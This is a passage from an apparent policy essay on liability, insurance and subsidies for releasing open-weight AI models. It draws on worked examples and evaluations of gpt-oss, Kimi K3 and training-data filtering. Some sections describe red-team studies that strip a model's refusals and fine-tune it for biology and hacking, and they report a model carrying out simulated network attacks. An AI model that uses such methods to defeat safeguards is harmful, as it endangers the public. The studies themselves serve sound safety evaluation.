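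The limit may be lower than nine to one, because the Court added that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages of about the same size might be the most that due process allows. An outbreak that caused $100 million in harm would then cost the developer $200 million, and the developer's expected payments would be about $30 million. The Court also objected to punishing a defendant for other people's hypothetical claims, and nearly all of *N* is harm to people who aren't plaintiffs and haven't yet been hurt.

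The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not fill this gap. Its strict liability applies only to catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. An outbreak that killed ten people would probably not qualify, so its victims would have to rely on existing law. The bill therefore works best for disasters that cause at least about $1 billion in harm but no more than the developer can pay, which for our developer is $5 billion.

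### Preventing the small incident and leaving the large one

Punitive damages of this kind depend on what people in AI safety call warning shots, limited failures that reveal a larger danger. Weil acknowledges that the remedy does nothing about a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by a warning shot. A developer that expects no warning shot has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a smaller harm, and a catastrophe would bankrupt it with or without punitive damages.

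Developers might also make warning shots rarer without making catastrophes any less likely. Weil concedes in an online comment that his scheme could push them to do this, and says that is why the elasticity needs so much weight. The formula also provides some protection. Suppose the developer reduces the chance of the outbreak from 10 percent to 1 percent, perhaps by removing knowledge that amateurs would use but leaving what a skilled group would need. The expected payable harm falls to a tenth of what it was, so the punitive damages in each case rise tenfold, to $199 billion, and a developer that could pay them would save nothing on punitive damages on average.

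Ours can't pay, so the protection fails. It loses $5 billion whether the award is $19.9 billion or $199 billion, and it now faces only a 1 percent chance of an award. Its expected payments fall from $510 million to $60 million, and it publishes a model that is exactly as likely as before to cause a trillion-dollar disaster. Weil's remedy gets around the judgment-proof problem when small incidents are fairly common, but the problem returns as they become rare. (Avoiding incidents is different from avoiding tests that would reveal a danger, which liability can also encourage.)

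### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan thinks the risk of insolvency is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets can choose between a release that creates a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of damage and a more profitable one that creates a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might pay nothing if it convinced a jury that it had been careful, and the safer release would improve its chances. Because the developer would otherwise be ruined, even a small improvement gives it a strong reason to choose the safer release.

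Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that thorough testing and good safeguards may one day save the firm. Strict liability removes that argument, and he expects businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks, to make more of the decisions.

In another example, the developer has $5 billion and the possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion. It can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

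| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if liable | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, which costs it $60 million in precautions and expected loss combined. Suppose instead that a court applying negligence would find the basic regime negligent and accept the advanced one. The developer can then avoid liability by spending $50 million on the advanced regime, so it chooses that one, and the expected harm to others falls by half. Ramakrishnan is right that this is an advantage of negligence over strict liability.

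He also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. His figures don't support this for a company that cares only about money. If it took no precautions and was certain to be held liable, its expected loss would be $100 million, so it wouldn't spend $200 million to avoid that loss, whatever the court considered reasonable.

The same limit applies to the decision to publish. Negligence gives the developer a chance of paying nothing, but it can't make the developer pay more than it owns. Under either rule, the hazardous model costs our developer at most $10 million in expected damages. A court could decide that a careful company would have kept the weights on its own servers, but doing so would still mean giving up $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $10 million. Ramakrishnan's argument is a good reason to expect better precautions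 under negligence, though strangers can undo many of those precautions when the weights are open. Negligence still wouldn't provide the intended deterrence for a developer of this size.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for judgment-proof companies. The insurer bases the premium on the losses it expects to cover, so the developer pays for part of a possible disaster in advance and can't avoid that cost by going bankrupt. The law has to require the policy because, as Trout points out, a company has no reason to insure against damages it will never pay.

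Whether insurance deters our developer depends on the amount of cover. In 2024 Weil told AXRP that the largest policies were worth about $10 billion. Trout puts the largest single policies in the low billions and thinks no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. If our developer bought $10 billion of cover for the hazardous model, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $20 million. With the $10 million the developer expects to lose itself, the total cost would be $30 million, and it would still publish. It would need about $95 billion of cover at the same rate before it decided not to publish.

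Weil would use the insurance market to decide where punitive damages begin. Compensatory damages would apply to harms up to the largest policy a developer could buy, and the expected harm above that limit would go into *N*. A court would start with a low estimate of the limit. If a developer showed that it could get $100 billion of cover, the court would raise the estimate to that amount.

AI developers can't get nearly that much insurance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist insurers sell AI policies to other businesses, but the limits on these are between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

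Ordinary insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their policies altogether. More than 60 applied to do so in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. Many use standard wording that Verisk, a company that drafts policy language for the industry, made available from January 2026. One version removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Another removes coverage for injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers the company's products. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions apply to any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content, including text and code, which includes every model in the invented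 example.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI claims but says it has no current plans to do so. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the new wording, and quoted a lawyer who expects some to charge more for AI risks instead. The exclusions may change little for catastrophes, since existing policies, according to Trout, almost certainly leave out war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

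Insurers have reason to be cautious even apart from the shortage of data. They normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, so that premiums from customers without accidents cover the losses of the rest. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could harm all of them at once. For the same reason, the hazardous model falls outside Logue's enterprise liability, which requires that the remaining risk consist of separate, insurable accidents and that consumers have little financial incentive to protect themselves. A surgical robot can meet both conditions.

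Logue's proposed statute would replace lawsuits over covered injuries, including state tort claims, with fixed benefits like those in workers' compensation. That might suit the robot, but if the statute also covered open-weight models, it would rule out the punitive damages that Weil's remedy depends on.

Another objection to making companies insure everyone they might injure is that strict enterprise liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this would happen if the gain in safety were worth less than the increase in what those people pay to insure against injury. The objection is serious for products whose buyers pay for the maker's insurance through the price. It is weaker for weights released for free, and weaker still for someone who catches an engineered disease and never bought anything from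 the developer.

### Designing a mandate

Trout rejects a form of compulsory insurance that would make many companies buy policies of perhaps $100 million and let insurers exclude whatever they liked. He expects insurers to exclude catastrophes, the harms that liability handles worst. He prefers to require a few developers of the most advanced models to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological and chemical ones. They could not use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive adds nothing to what the developer can pay, since the money comes from the same owner.

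His conversations with insurers suggest that few would sell this cover. They might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and would probably refuse to sell policies well above $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. If every release required one, the developer of the small model would abandon the release, since it would gain only $5 million, but the developer of the hazardous model would still buy the policy and release its model.

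A well-informed insurer would charge the small model much less, but CSIS reports that insurers can't yet tell a well-run AI business from a reckless one. Until they can, a general insurance mandate will most burden releases that make little money, regardless of how dangerous they are. This is a good reason to apply the mandate only to the most advanced models, as Trout recommends.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, or that the government force insurers to provide cover jointly, to fill the gap in the supply of insurance. Both have precedents in nuclear power, which the paper treats as a model for AI. Private insurers would not cover American reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to provide a federal backstop. The specialist insurer that now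 covers the plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

Much of this depends on the insurer being able to return to the plant. An insurer could examine an open-weight model before release and might refuse to cover it, which would be valuable. After release, it could not inspect the copies, require repairs or shut anything down. The model bill would keep the developer liable for five years, so a policy renewed every year wouldn't be enough. If the company failed in the second year, nobody would pay for the remaining three. A mandate for open weights would have to require developers to obtain five years of cover before publication.

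Trout also restricts his argument to accidents, setting aside deliberate attacks and misuse. An open-weight developer isn't the attacker, so in principle it can insure against lawsuits over other people's crimes. But although the insurer can demand better safeguards from the developer, it has no influence over the criminals, who can remove those safeguards.

Another proposal, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls shared residual liability, would make AI companies bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. This would give them a reason to share safety research and to object to a rival's reckless release. It would also make more money available to victims. But companies that keep their weights private would have to pay for releases they had no power to stop.

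Trout has also suggested that the government could insure disasters too large for the market, charging each developer according to its risk. For the hazardous model, an accurate premium would be about $2 billion, and no developer would pay that to gain $200 million. This would solve the judgment-proof problem completely. But the premium is effectively a tax, and officials would have to estimate each model's danger before its release. Liability was appealing largely because it seemed to make such estimates unnecessary. A post for LawAI also attributes the limited value of liability against many major AI risks to the limits of private insurers. It notes that California's later AI law, S.B. 53, limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

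### Universities and volunteers

Universities, as well as companies, publish model weights. A university has buildings, savings and a reputation to lose, so the threat of damages gives it some reason to take care. But its general liability policy may soon exclude generative AI, and a research group that had to buy separate insurance for each release would probably publish fewer models.

A volunteer is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Someone with savings of $50,000 who published the hazardous model could expect to pay $100 in damages, so liability would hardly affect the decision to publish. No volunteer could afford the insurance premium for either the hazardous model or the small one, so a general insurance mandate would amount to a ban on publishing for people without money.

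The Future of Life Institute's bill has an exemption for universities but none for volunteers. However, it applies only to general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is far more than most volunteers can afford. A mandate with the same threshold would affect almost no volunteers for now, though more will reach it as computing gets cheaper.

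Exempting universities by name is harder to justify, because a hazardous model is just as dangerous when a university publishes it. A company could also avoid the premium by finding an academic partner to publish its model. Exempting models that pose little danger would protect the same researchers without creating that loophole.

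## Benefits the developer does not collect

Lord Justice Bramwell could treat the traction engine's earnings as a measure of its worth because the people who wanted its services paid for them. If the owner had collected only a tenth of what the engine was worth to the district but still had to pay for all the hay it burned, he might have scrapped it even though nearly everyone wanted him to keep it.

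The developer of the general model is in that position. The release is worth $50 million to the developer and $400 million to everyone else, so it would bring $450 million of benefit against $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer compares its own $50 million with the full $100 million and keeps the weights private, so society loses a net $350 million. The developer expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes, so the damages aren't too high. This objection is therefore harder to answer than complaints about confused juries or vague standards, because better courts wouldn't help.

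### From lions to language models

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, has worked on this problem since 1996. The usual economic theory recommends strict liability for activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care. In *Duty in Tort Law*, Hylton (2006) points out that some danger remains in almost everything people do, so the theory seems to recommend strict liability for nearly all of it. The theory also doesn't explain why someone who keeps a lion in the backyard is strictly liable, while some courts have judged zoos by the more lenient standard of negligence. Hylton's explanation is that the neighbors get very little from the backyard lion, while the public benefits a good deal from a zoo.

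He would therefore compare the costs an activity imposes on outsiders with the benefits it gives them. If the costs are much larger, strict liability is the better rule because it discourages the activity. If the two are about equal, negligence is better because a careful defendant pays nothing for the remaining harm, which roughly makes up for the benefits he doesn't collect. If the benefits are much larger, the law should impose no duty of care at all, which subsidizes the activity by sparing people even the cost of precautions.

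Hylton (2008) argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* that the choice of liability rule depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks and on how far an activity's benefits and risks go to others. Stein (2017) gives benefits an even larger role in *The Domain of Torts*, arguing that the kind of benefit a defendant sought determines which liability rules courts apply.

Hylton's test puts the three invented releases in different categories. The small model's external benefit is fifty times its expected harm, and the general model's is four times its expected harm. The hazardous model's expected harm of $2 billion is four times its external benefit of $500 million, so it belongs in the same category as the backyard lion. Hylton's theory is a strong argument against one rule for all open-weight releases, but it supports strict liability for the releases that defenders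 of liability most want to stop.

Ramakrishnan cites Hylton's 2008 article but reaches a less favorable conclusion about strict liability. He thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models because, like computers or the internet, they are useful in so many fields that no developer could charge for all their benefits. He would apply negligence to the hazardous model as well.

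This requires courts to ask whether the release itself was reasonable, so Ramakrishnan needs a more ambitious kind of negligence than Hylton's, in which a careful defendant pays nothing however often he acts. Courts could use the formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Here the precaution is keeping the weights private, and its cost is the total benefit that everyone would lose. For the general model, the precaution would cost $450 million and prevent $100 million in expected harm, so publishing is reasonable. For the hazardous model, it would cost $700 million and prevent $2 billion, so publishing is negligent. Publishing the small model is clearly reasonable. A court that applied the formula correctly would get all three right, while strict liability gives the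 wrong result for the general model.

Negligence is hard to apply correctly because the jury would have to estimate benefits scattered among millions of users. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* warns that even small errors in applying it, including errors that favor neither side on average, substantially distort how much care people take. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence could also discourage useful releases because of mistakes and legal costs. He suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early, which is sensible as long as they don't also dismiss strong ones.

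Vaccines are the usual example of liability suppressing a beneficial product, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some off the market or reduced their production.

### Why free weights are an extreme case

Most companies collect a fair share of the value they create because they can charge for it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that ability, since anyone with enough computers can run the model and sell access to it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of 23 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Users of open models keep most of that difference, and their payments go to the company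 that runs the model, which is often not the one that trained it.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied why developers publish anyway by fitting an economic model of developers' choices to data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons. Developers' gains from a release are therefore largely hoped-for future ones, and a company can easily give up on them once its lawyers predict lawsuits.

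The developer also escapes liability for some of the harm. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI then releases something that hurts people. No court would hold Meta liable for its contribution. Even a developer that could pay any award would be charged for less than the full harm, which offsets some of the benefit it doesn't collect. For the general model, these uncharged harms would have to be very large to matter, since its total benefit exceeds its expected harm by $350 million.

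### Keeping strict liability and paying for the benefit

Shavell accepts that external benefits are a problem for strict liability but thinks lawmakers should solve it separately. In his example, a blasting company causes $5,000 of harm on each job and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefit, perhaps because the people it hires are less likely to turn to crime. Ideally, it would pay $4,000 per job. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, while under negligence it pays nothing if it is careful. Strict liability combined with a $1,000 subsidy brings its net payment to $4,000.

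For an open-weight release, the equivalent is full liability plus a subsidy equal to the external benefit, *e*. If the developer can pay the damages it owes, this gives the right answer for all three models.

| Release | Developer's gain | Subsidy | Expected damages | Net result for the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $5 million | $50 million | $1 million | gains $54 million | publishes |
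| General model | $50 million | $400 million | $100 million | gains $350 million | publishes |
| Hazardous model | $200 million | $500 million | $2 billion | loses $1.3 billion | withholds |

The developer's net result is now the same as society's, so it has no reason to choose differently. Officials wouldn't need to set the subsidy very accurately. Any subsidy above $50 million would get the general model published, and the hazardous model would stay private unless officials offered more than $1.8 billion. Most of the wasted money would go to the developer of the small model, which would have published it without a subsidy.

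The scheme fails if the developer can't pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets has an expected loss from a catastrophe of only $10 million, and it would now receive $500 million for releasing the hazardous model. The subsidy would also undo the effect of Weil's punitive damages. Without a limit, those damages raised the developer's expected payments to about $510 million, which outweighs a gain of $200 million but not the $700 million it would gain with the subsidy. If victims could seize the subsidy as well, expected payments would rise only to about $560 million. A government that subsidized open releases would therefore have to exclude hazardous models, which means estimating their danger in advance.

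Weil also prefers grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He argues that exempting developers from liability is a subsidy too, but a badly targeted one. The invented releases support his argument. An exemption is worth $1 million to the developer of the small model, $100 million to the developer of the general model and $2 billion to the developer of the hazardous model, if that developer could pay the damages. The most dangerous model gets the largest subsidy, regardless of how useful it is.

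Weil would accept an exemption only if liability reduced benefits more than it reduced risk and there were no better way to reward the benefits. The general model meets the first condition, since withholding it gives up $450 million of benefit to avoid $100 million of harm. Whether it meets the second depends on whether anyone could actually run the subsidy.

If nobody can, Shavell concedes that either strict liability or negligence might be better, depending on the size of the harm and the benefit. His blasting example suggests a rough test, which is that strict liability is closer to the right charge when the expected harm is more than twice the external benefit. Strict liability overcharges by the external benefit, while a negligence rule that ignores the decision to act undercharges by the harm minus the benefit. The hazardous model meets this test because its expected harm is four times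 the external benefit, while the general model's ratio of a quarter falls far below the threshold.

### Subsidizing a model or its abilities

Ramakrishnan thinks the subsidy would be hard to administer even for a familiar technology like cars, and harder for one whose uses nobody can list in advance. He also objects that a developer decides what a model can do as well as whether to publish it. Suppose a user asks for code that has innocent uses but could also hurt somebody. If the developer must pay for any injury, it will want the model to refuse, even when the user is probably harmless and the code useful. A grant for publishing the model, however generous, doesn't remove that incentive.

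Suppose that $60 million of the general model's $100 million of expected harm comes from its ability to find flaws in software, and that this ability is worth $10 million to the developer and $200 million to everyone else. The government offers $400 million to any developer that publishes such a model. A developer that removes this ability before publication saves $60 million in damages, gives up $10 million of benefit and still receives the whole grant. Society avoids $60 million of harm but loses $210 million of benefit.

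A subsidy that fell by $200 million when the skill disappeared would solve this, but officials would have to value each ability separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme soon and isn't sure it should, given the expertise needed to run it. Until one exists, he wants courts not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits.

He also considers having the government pay developers after an injury, as part of the lawsuit. That would amount to the government compensating people whom AI has hurt, and he sees no point in making those people prove a case against the developer first when it would be simpler to pay them directly.

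His objection is stronger for open weights than for a model on a company's own servers. OpenAI, for example, lets customers verify their identity to use its models for potentially risky cybersecurity work. A developer that publishes weights can't distinguish between users this way or rely on the model's refusals. It has to give an ability to everyone or remove it from the model. But liability should encourage developers to remove some abilities. If helping to design a pathogen does more harm than good, a developer that removes this ability for fear of lawsuits has made the right decision.

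Shavell and Weil have a better answer than Ramakrishnan allows on the decision to publish, since even a crude subsidy would get the general model released. But Ramakrishnan is probably right that no workable subsidy would be precise enough to guide decisions about individual abilities. No government now pays developers anything close to *e* for publishing weights, and a legislature that adopted strict liability first would stop the general model's release until the subsidy followed. That is a good reason to exempt models like it from strict liability, but not to exempt the hazardous model, which should stay private with or without a subsidy.

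### How large the benefits are

The $400 million figure is invented, and real figures are hard to find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and it uses related estimates instead. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that openly shared work adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. A 2024 study projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 percent of national output in the long run. These figures suggest that giving things away can create a lot of value, but they are weak evidence about open-weight models, because ordinary free software doesn't carry risks such as helping someone start an epidemic.

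Nagle and Yue made the most direct estimate of what customers could save by using open models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. Closed models accounted for about 80 percent of use there, although open ones were much cheaper and typically performed at least 90 percent as well. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open rival with both a lower price and better test scores. They estimated that switching to those rivals would have cut average prices by about 70 percent, which comes to $24.8 billion a year when extrapolated to the whole market.

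This number measures savings that customers could have made but didn't, so supporters of open models should be careful with it. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more people who already use open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed. Their method resembles one that Nagle and other colleagues had used to value free software, by estimating the cost of buying a substitute. The resulting estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion a year is still substantial, but it is a small fraction of the headline figure and is spread over every open model on the market.

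Neither figure includes the benefits of models that people run on their own machines, versions that others have fine-tuned, or what researchers and competitors learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could be larger than the ones they measured. However, Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that the larger figure also ignores the cost of switching, which can be considerable for a company that has built its software around one model. Some customers may also have had good reasons to stay, such as reliability or security, that test scores don't measure.

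*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American companies are moving work to Chinese models to save money. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Customers are therefore probably saving more this way now than in 2025, though nobody seems to have repeated the calculation.

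Some of this research has ties to organizations with an interest in open source. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, although the acknowledgments in his paper with Yue name no funder. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle 2025) discloses that Meta, which publishes its own models, commissioned the foundation's review of earlier evidence. In a version of the same announcement, PyTorch, a software project that Meta started, reports that about 63 percent of companies actively use open models. That figure shows that the models are popular, but not how much companies gain from them, because a company can use a free model that is barely better than the alternative.

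### Research and computer security

Safety research is harder to value. Ramakrishnan doesn't estimate the value of giving outside researchers access to weights, which could be large if their work prevents a later disaster. But much of that work doesn't require publishing the weights, since a developer could share them only with trusted researchers. Only research that couldn't be done this way should count as a benefit of publishing, but critics of liability tend to count all safety research.

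Open models can also help people defend their computers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that their most credible near-term use will be as parts of a larger system, where they might sort through possible flaws, draft repairs, or examine private code that a company can't send to an outside service. The company would still have to pay for computers, engineers and testing. A cheap model can cost more overall than an expensive one if it raises many false alarms, because someone has to check each alarm.

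Ramakrishnan makes the bolder argument that once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, yet strict liability would still stop the release. He cites the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reported in 2024 that security experts generally agree that publishing security tools does more good than harm. But he calls the effect of AI models on the balance between attack and defense an open question, and conventional security tools are much narrower than a model that can plan and run an attack by itself. Defenders can also get a head start without publication. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to organizations including operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely.

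### Whether the benefits come from the dangerous models

Society loses little from liability aimed at hazardous models if most of the benefit comes from safe ones. The available evidence gives some reason to doubt that it does. In Nagle and Yue's study, much of the potential saving came from six of the most capable open models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Of the more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Businesses evidently want models that can replace the best closed ones, so defenders of liability shouldn't assume that small, harmless models would satisfy people equally well.

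The size of the benefit could even change the answer for the hazardous model. Its release would be worthwhile if the external benefit exceeded $1.8 billion. Had customers made all the savings that Nagle and Yue identified, the six models might have been worth up to about $4 billion each in a single year. On the lower figure, which counts the savings customers actually made, every open model on the market together was worth at most $1.23 billion. So someone who trusts the higher estimate could defend publishing a model with $2 billion of expected harm, and someone who trusts the lower one could not. (Both overstate what society would lose by going without any one model if others could do the same work.)

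However, a model can be capable without being hazardous. Nagle and Yue measured price and performance, not danger, so their figures don't show how much of the saving depends on abilities that could do serious harm. If the developer could remove the hazardous model's knowledge of pathogens and preserve $450 million of the $500 million external benefit, deterring the original version would cost everyone else only $50 million. Deterring a model with dangerous hacking abilities would cost much more, because companies use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software.

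## How much danger a release adds when similar models exist

When several models can do the same work, customers and criminals both lose little if one of them stays private. The hazardous model's $2 billion of expected harm is based on the assumption that no other model could help a small group cause the same disaster. If someone has already published one that could, withholding the hazardous model would prevent much less than $2 billion of harm.

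People who study open models use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other published models, models offered through a company's website, search engines and textbooks. A very dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk. The reply to the chilling objection works only if some releases have a high marginal risk, because deterring a release with a low one gives up its benefits without reducing the danger.

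### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the idea its standard form. They complained that researchers often described what an open model could do without comparing it with anything. A model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so does the internet, and two studies of the time had found that language models did not significantly improve on it for someone planning a biological attack. They proposed six steps for analyzing any kind of misuse:

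1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and the resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defenses against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable, because people were already using open image models to make them in vast numbers and they foresaw no good defense. For programs that search software for flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded at this with an open model and expected defenders to keep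 better access to the best tools.

That judgment about software flaws dates from 2024. Kapoor and colleagues warned that it assumed the balance between attack and defense wouldn't change dramatically as models improved, and models have improved greatly since. They also said that their framework can't settle whether to publish a model, because it offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit.

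### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices real help in making known biological threats. It also asked whether the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

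In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, because testing it with refusals intact would not have answered either question. They were simulating an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They then compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High, and with three Chinese open models.

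In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on one test, slightly beat DeepSeek R1 on another, and was within the margin of error of all three other open models on a third. It was clearly better than them only on a new test, about what had gone wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

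The extra training in hacking barely improved the model's performance. The altered model still did worse than o3, and no model in the study completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the researchers. Most of the altered model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working.

OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and published the model. The comparison probably overstates the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals, because the researchers did not give the rivals the same extra training. But an attacker with better data might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. OpenAI also had a reason to want a favorable answer, though it published enough detail for others to dispute its conclusion. On these results, a release like gpt-oss should not incur liability.

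### Government tests of Kimi K3

Within a year, open models were much better at hacking. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two government institutes, UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

In one test, models had to turn each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent, and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The worst thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any code he likes on the victim's machine. The strongest models managed this for 20 of the 41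 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 managed it for none.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems by itself once someone has given it a way in.

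A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable over long hacking tasks than the open models the firm had tested before. At the end of 2025, every model with published results had scored zero on one of the tests Irregular follows.

Kimi K3's marginal risk depends on the comparison. It added a good deal to what was technically possible with GLM-5.2, another open model, but nothing to what was possible with the best closed models. For criminal misuse, an open model is usually the fairer comparison, because ordinary customers can't switch off the American closed models' safeguards, as the institutes did for the test. Closed models still matter, though, because their safeguards can fail, as Kapoor and colleagues warned.

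The average scores may also understate the change. The institutes had previously seen four models complete the network attack, all of them closed. An attack that stops at step 11 may be worthless to a thief, so a model that sometimes finishes can add far more danger than you would expect from six extra steps.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Instead of relying on safeguards that strangers can undo, a developer could try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material.

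O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several small models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it classed as harmless. The stricter version discarded between 8 and 9.5 percent of documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

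The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subject, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering is the closest thing yet to a protection that survives retraining. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defenses in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The researchers also measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, and their models were tiny by current standards.

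Cutting the material back may not be enough. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. The model still did as well on biology tests as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

Moonshot tried removing training material for a far larger model, targeting hacking instead of biology. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, with weights promised by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model get better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Before the open release, the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint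 and three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results for other models too.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
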